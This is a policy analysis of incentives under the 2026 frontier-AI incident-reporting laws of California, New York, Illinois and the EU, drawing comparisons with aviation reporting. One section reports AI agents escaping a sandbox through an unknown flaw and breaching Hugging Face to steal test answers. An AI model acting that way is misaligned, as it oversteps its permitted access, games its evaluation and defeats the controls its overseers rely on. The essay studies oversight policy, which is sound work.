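A large number of reports is weak evidence of trust, because it may reflect heavier traffic, closer surveillance or a simpler reporting form. Admissions that nobody else could have made are better evidence. About 70% of early reports to NASA included information about human error, and a NASA official told Congress that people often admitted mistakes they had told nobody else about. But Bond said that observers or third parties had reported 60% of the incidents involving human error. If both figures are right, a little over a quarter of the reports came from the people who made the mistakes.

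The EPA's policy does less well by this standard, since *Big Field, Small Potatoes* found that companies' disclosures were mostly minor. Companies evidently trusted the EPA with reports of paperwork failures. It is harder to say whether they would have trusted it with reports of serious pollution, because the policy did not cover it.

The regulator's own record also matters, especially in cases where it wanted to punish a known violation but did not because of its promise. Bond presented the 116 blocked cases as a failure of the system, but to a pilot deciding whether to report, they were evidence that the FAA had kept its word.

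The most convincing test would compare reports with an independent record, as in the studies of hidden injuries, before and after the promise changed. Some airlines automatically collect data on each flight's path and engines, which could reveal altitude errors that air traffic control missed. If pilots reported a smaller share of these errors after the FAA narrowed the waiver, that would probably mean they had lost trust in the promise. The airline would also have to promise not to punish pilots for what its data revealed, and the pilots would have to believe it.

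## What the reporting laws for frontier AI developers reward and punish

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union can penalize frontier AI developers that fail to report incidents. Their laws shield reports from public view but do not promise a lower penalty in return for a report. By contrast, a pilot who reports a violation to NASA may avoid a suspension.

### The rules in December 2026

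California acted first, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it is now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. The EU's AI Act already covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

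| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
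| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No outside investigation of incidents |

The three states use the same definition of a *critical safety incident*, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
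- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In an incident report, a developer only has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a short statement and say whether it involved internal use of the model.

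In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (definition quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The code of practice allows two days for a first report on such a disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine.

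New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines ten times as large, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment reduced them to their present level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state is nevertheless preparing to enforce the law. It has opened an online portal for developers, and in November its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review.

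The state laws also have a gap in their penalties. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the fines apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company can train a dangerous model before it has much revenue.

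### What happens to a developer that reports

None of these is a report-contingent rule, because a developer's fines, fees and compute do not depend on what it reports about itself. But several provisions make reporting more or less attractive:

| Provision | Where | Effect on a developer that reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for failing to report | All four | It avoids this fine |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Three states | Journalists and rivals cannot demand the report |
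| Officials' power to share reports | Three states | Other agencies may learn of the incident |
| Fine for breaking its own safety framework | Three states | It may have supplied the evidence for this fine |
| Assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing | EU | It has not confessed, but the Commission can still fine it on the facts |
| Fees to cover running costs | New York, Illinois | It pays the same as if it had stayed silent |

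The three states require large developers to publish and follow a *safety framework*, a document that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may therefore hesitate to report an incident that happened because its staff ignored the framework.

Who receives the reports also matters, as the FAA learned when it handed its reporting system to NASA. In Illinois, developers must send their reports to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, and only the attorney general can sue them for penalties. New York's reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them to the attorney general. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which can share them with other state agencies. None of the three laws bars the attorney general from using a report as evidence against the developer that sent it.

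All three states will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Removing names protects a frontier developer less than it protects a pilot, who is one of thousands. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which one a summary describes.

### What a $1 million fine can achieve

A company that expects publicity about an incident to cost it $50 million, and estimates a 20% chance that a regulator would discover the incident if it were hidden, will report it publicly only if the fine for hiding it is at least $200 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a developer would have to commit 200 violations there to be fined that much. In New York it would take 68.

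The same condition can be turned around to ask how much publicity a developer would put up with before it preferred to hide an incident. If the report itself brings no fine, the answer is pF/(1 − p), where p is the chance of detection and F is the fine for hiding:

| Chance of detection | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $3 million | Fine of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.25 million | $0.75 million | $50 million |
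| 50% | $1 million | $3 million | $200 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $27 million | $1.8 billion |

At a 20% chance of detection, California's fine is enough only if publicity would cost the developer less than $250,000.

Confidentiality helps far more. Suppose publicity would still cost $50 million, but a report to the state becomes public only if it leaks. Hiding the incident then costs the developer 0.2 × $51 million, or $10.2 million on average, so the developer expects to lose less by reporting if it thinks the chance of a leak is below 20.4%. Without the fine, that threshold would be 20%, so nearly all of the incentive comes from the developer's belief that the state will keep its report private. An exemption from public-records requests only partly supports that belief, because it might not stop an opponent in a lawsuit from demanding the report.

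The fine for breaking a safety framework discourages developers from reporting incidents. Suppose an incident happened because a developer broke its framework, and reporting it would certainly lead to a $1 million fine. Leaving publicity aside, a developer that hides the incident risks that fine and a second one for not reporting. In California, the two fines total at most $2 million, so the developer reports only if the chance of detection is at least 50%. In New York and Illinois, the fine for the second violation could be $3 million, in which case a 25% chance of detection is enough.

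The EU's maximum fine is much larger. A developer with worldwide turnover above about $6.7 billion could be fined more than $200 million. The Commission may well impose much less, and developers will respond to the fine they expect rather than to the maximum.

Other provisions raise the chance that a developer is caught hiding a problem. Members of the public can report incidents, and a developer may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic risk or a violation. An employee who knows about a hidden incident may be a greater threat to the developer than an inspector who has to find it from outside.

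### The Hugging Face breach

The first major test came in July 2026, when California's law was the only one of the three states' laws in force. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried out the attack (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

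OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. As far as anyone outside the company could tell, nobody had told them to.

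California officials concluded that the breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests why. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. That leaves deception by the model, which has several conditions:

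| Condition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Perhaps. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they tried to hide it |
| OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke this behaviour | Arguably. The test was meant to provoke hacking, but not an attack on a real company |
| The incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful. The damage was small and far from a mass-casualty event |

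A developer has to report only if all of these conditions hold. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether the conditions hold until someone has done an investigation, which the report is meant to start.

The EU's rules did cover the breach, according to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, which warns that they may not cover future incidents. OpenAI notified the AI Office. However, the EU does not require an independent investigation of incidents or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy.)

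### How much the disclosure proves

OpenAI told the public about the breach although no American law clearly required it to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. An optimist could conclude that developers are willing to disclose embarrassing incidents without being required to.

But Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI had reason to expect that investigators would trace the attack. Suppose disclosing voluntarily would cost a developer $50 million, and being exposed by someone else would cost it $100 million because its silence would look like a cover-up. Even without a fine, the developer does better to disclose if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50%. Hugging Face's announcement could easily have pushed OpenAI's estimate above that level. A company that always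 discloses would have done the same, so we cannot tell from this case whether OpenAI always discloses or does so only when it expects to be exposed.

The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta are slightly better evidence, though they may also have been easier to make. A company that admits to a breakout just after its largest rival has done the same attracts less attention than it would alone. Anthropic and Meta may also have feared that the companies whose systems their models had entered would now check their own records.

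The notice to the EU is weaker evidence of willingness to disclose, because the law required it. Still, the legal threat was limited, since the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

The more serious problem is that nobody knows how many incidents developers have not disclosed. In July, Arnold and Llerena were still asking whether OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack. If a breakout reaches another company, that company may notice it, but if an agent escapes its sandbox and then stops, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs.

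Researchers could estimate how often developers report incidents by counting how many of the incidents found independently by victims or government evaluators the developer had already reported. If developers had reported 15 out of 20, the reporting rate for such incidents would be about 75%. The rate would probably be lower for incidents without a victim, just as workers are less likely to file claims for minor injuries.

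The breach shows that California's definition leaves out an event most people would expect an AI safety law to cover. It also shows how little a company may disclose when it reports voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena list basic questions that OpenAI's summary did not answer, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the company took to notice and what instructions the agents had received. They add that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not, which gives other developers a reason to disclose less.

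### Reasons not to look

Coors found its illegal emissions by paying for an environmental review, and the state responded by seeking fines. The AI laws could similarly discourage developers from investigating. In California, the 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A developer there cannot delay its report by putting off a formal conclusion, but it can still avoid learning the facts.

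Suppose engineers notice a model behaving strangely and think there is a 30% chance that a full investigation would reveal a reportable incident. Investigating would cost $500,000, and a report would cost another $5 million in legal fees, delays and publicity, so the developer would lose $2 million on average by investigating. Even if the state treated deliberate ignorance as a failure to report, and had a 20% chance of proving it, the expected fine would be at most 0.3 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $60,000. The developer might investigate anyway to protect its own business, but the law adds very little incentive.

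The rules on risk assessments have the same weakness. Large developers must send the states a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the laws do not set how thorough an assessment has to be. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company gains by assessing less rigorously or not at all when its duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum requirements.

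Safety frameworks are supposed to prevent this. They must describe how the developer assesses the risks of internal use and identifies critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a developer that does not follow its framework. However, developers write their own frameworks, and a promise to review every unexplained action by a model within a day is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate monitoring". The fine therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, much as the ratchet effect gives factories a reason to produce less.

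Illinois's annual audit is the strongest check in the three state laws. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to have experience with frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and it bars pay that depends on the results. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit covers the rules on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could still find that a developer had not followed its own procedure for identifying incidents. But if that procedure was weak, the developer could pass the audit with little effort to find incidents.

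Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. This limits how ignorant developers can remain about their models before an incident, but it does not guarantee a thorough inquiry afterwards.

### Wider triggers

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to Engadget, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. The amendment would add a duty to look for such conduct as well as a wider definition, and most other proposals don't address the lack of a duty to look.

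It is also narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not a model that escaped its sandbox without reaching another company, or one that deleted files without exposing them. OpenAI may also have a commercial reason for the request, though that alone would not make the rule a bad one. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules after the breach, so a monitoring requirement might cost it less than it would cost competitors. Whirlpool was in a similar position when it lobbied for stricter refrigerator standards.

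CalMatters reported that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend ways to extend mandatory reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents. He also asked for recommendations on outside safety evaluators, independent verification of safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Some of these ideas were in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. California released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight on November 18, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

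GovAI would go further and require developers to report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so regulators could learn from them sooner, but they are also the incidents that outsiders are least likely to discover. If reporting a near miss could bring a penalty, a developer with a 5% chance of being caught would report only if it were at least 95% sure of lenient treatment. Extending the duty without changing how regulators treat developers that report might therefore lead to few additional reports.

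Arnold and Llerena propose matching the burden of a report to the severity of the event. Developers would report a wide range of surprising events briefly and at regular intervals, and only the most severe would require an immediate notice and a detailed account. Arnold and Llerena would also let developers combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer does not suffer for having found a problem. However, a regulator cannot ask follow-up questions about an incident if it doesn't know which developer reported it.

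*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Developers design their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. This is a reasonable defence of starting with light requirements, but the approach works only if the government receives the evidence. The report acknowledges that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

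### A safe harbour worth having

GovAI also recommends pilot schemes for a safe harbour, to encourage early and candid reports. A safe harbour is only as valuable as the penalties it removes, and there is little to remove under the state laws, which do not fine a developer for having an incident. A state could promise not to use a report to prove that the developer broke its safety framework, but this would usually save the developer at most $1 million. Lawsuits and lost customers are likely to cost more, and a state agency does not control those.

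Legislators could protect developers further by barring the use of incident reports in lawsuits, but victims would then find it harder to prove negligence. One compromise would protect the report but let courts obtain the underlying logs, so that the developer gained nothing in a lawsuit by staying silent. The safe harbour could also exclude incidents that caused serious harm, as NASA's excludes accidents.

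Some of GovAI's other recommendations would make a safe harbour work better. Being able to identify reliably which developer's agent carried out an attack would make detection more likely, so developers would need less trust in the state's promise before they reported. Rules on which data to preserve would make it harder for lawyers to prevent a damaging record from existing. Independent investigations of serious incidents would give developers less control over which facts the regulator sees.

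A pilot would also show whether developers believe the state's promise of a safe harbour. The state could offer it for one kind of incident, such as sandbox escapes, and then ask independent auditors to examine a random sample of developers' logs. If the auditors found few unreported escapes, the promise would probably be working.

### Slowdowns, premiums and compute

As of December 2026, none of the four laws ties an insurance premium or a compute limit to incident reports. New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of running the scheme, whatever their safety record. They also forbid these developers to operate without paying that share and filing a disclosure statement, which covers ownership and contacts rather than risk. The states use training compute only to decide which models the laws cover. The EU comes closest to a limit, because the Commission can ask a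 developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but no schedule links this power to the number or severity of reported incidents.

Frontier developers therefore do not yet face the two-layer problem, in which firms that get favourable terms for reporting low risk have a reason to hide incidents later. Several proposals could change this. In November, California's advisers suggested that the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement. In September, several industry leaders endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in AI development, according to CalMatters. President Trump dismissed such calls as a conspiracy.

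The effect on reporting depends on what triggers the slowdown. Suppose a regulator would order a pause whenever it learned of a serious incident, and the pause would cost the developer $100 million. A developer that reports the incident loses $100 million for certain, while one that hides it loses $100 million plus the fine, but only if the regulator finds out. With a 30% chance of detection, the fine would have to be at least $233 million to make reporting worthwhile. With a $1 million fine, a developer would report only if the chance of detection were at least about 99%.

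An industry-wide slowdown would weaken a developer's motive to hide its own incidents, because hiding them would not exempt it from the slowdown. Some of the motive would remain if each new report made the slowdown longer. Each of twelve equal plants under a common standard has little influence on that standard, but frontier AI has only a few large developers, and a single report of a serious breakout could affect them all.

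Legislators could instead reserve the pause for developers that had hidden an incident. The pause would then act like a $100 million fine for not reporting, and developers that reported promptly could continue. But an honest report may describe a model too dangerous to keep running. A regulator would need to stop that model whatever it had promised, so the most it could credibly promise is to end the pause once the developer has fixed the fault.
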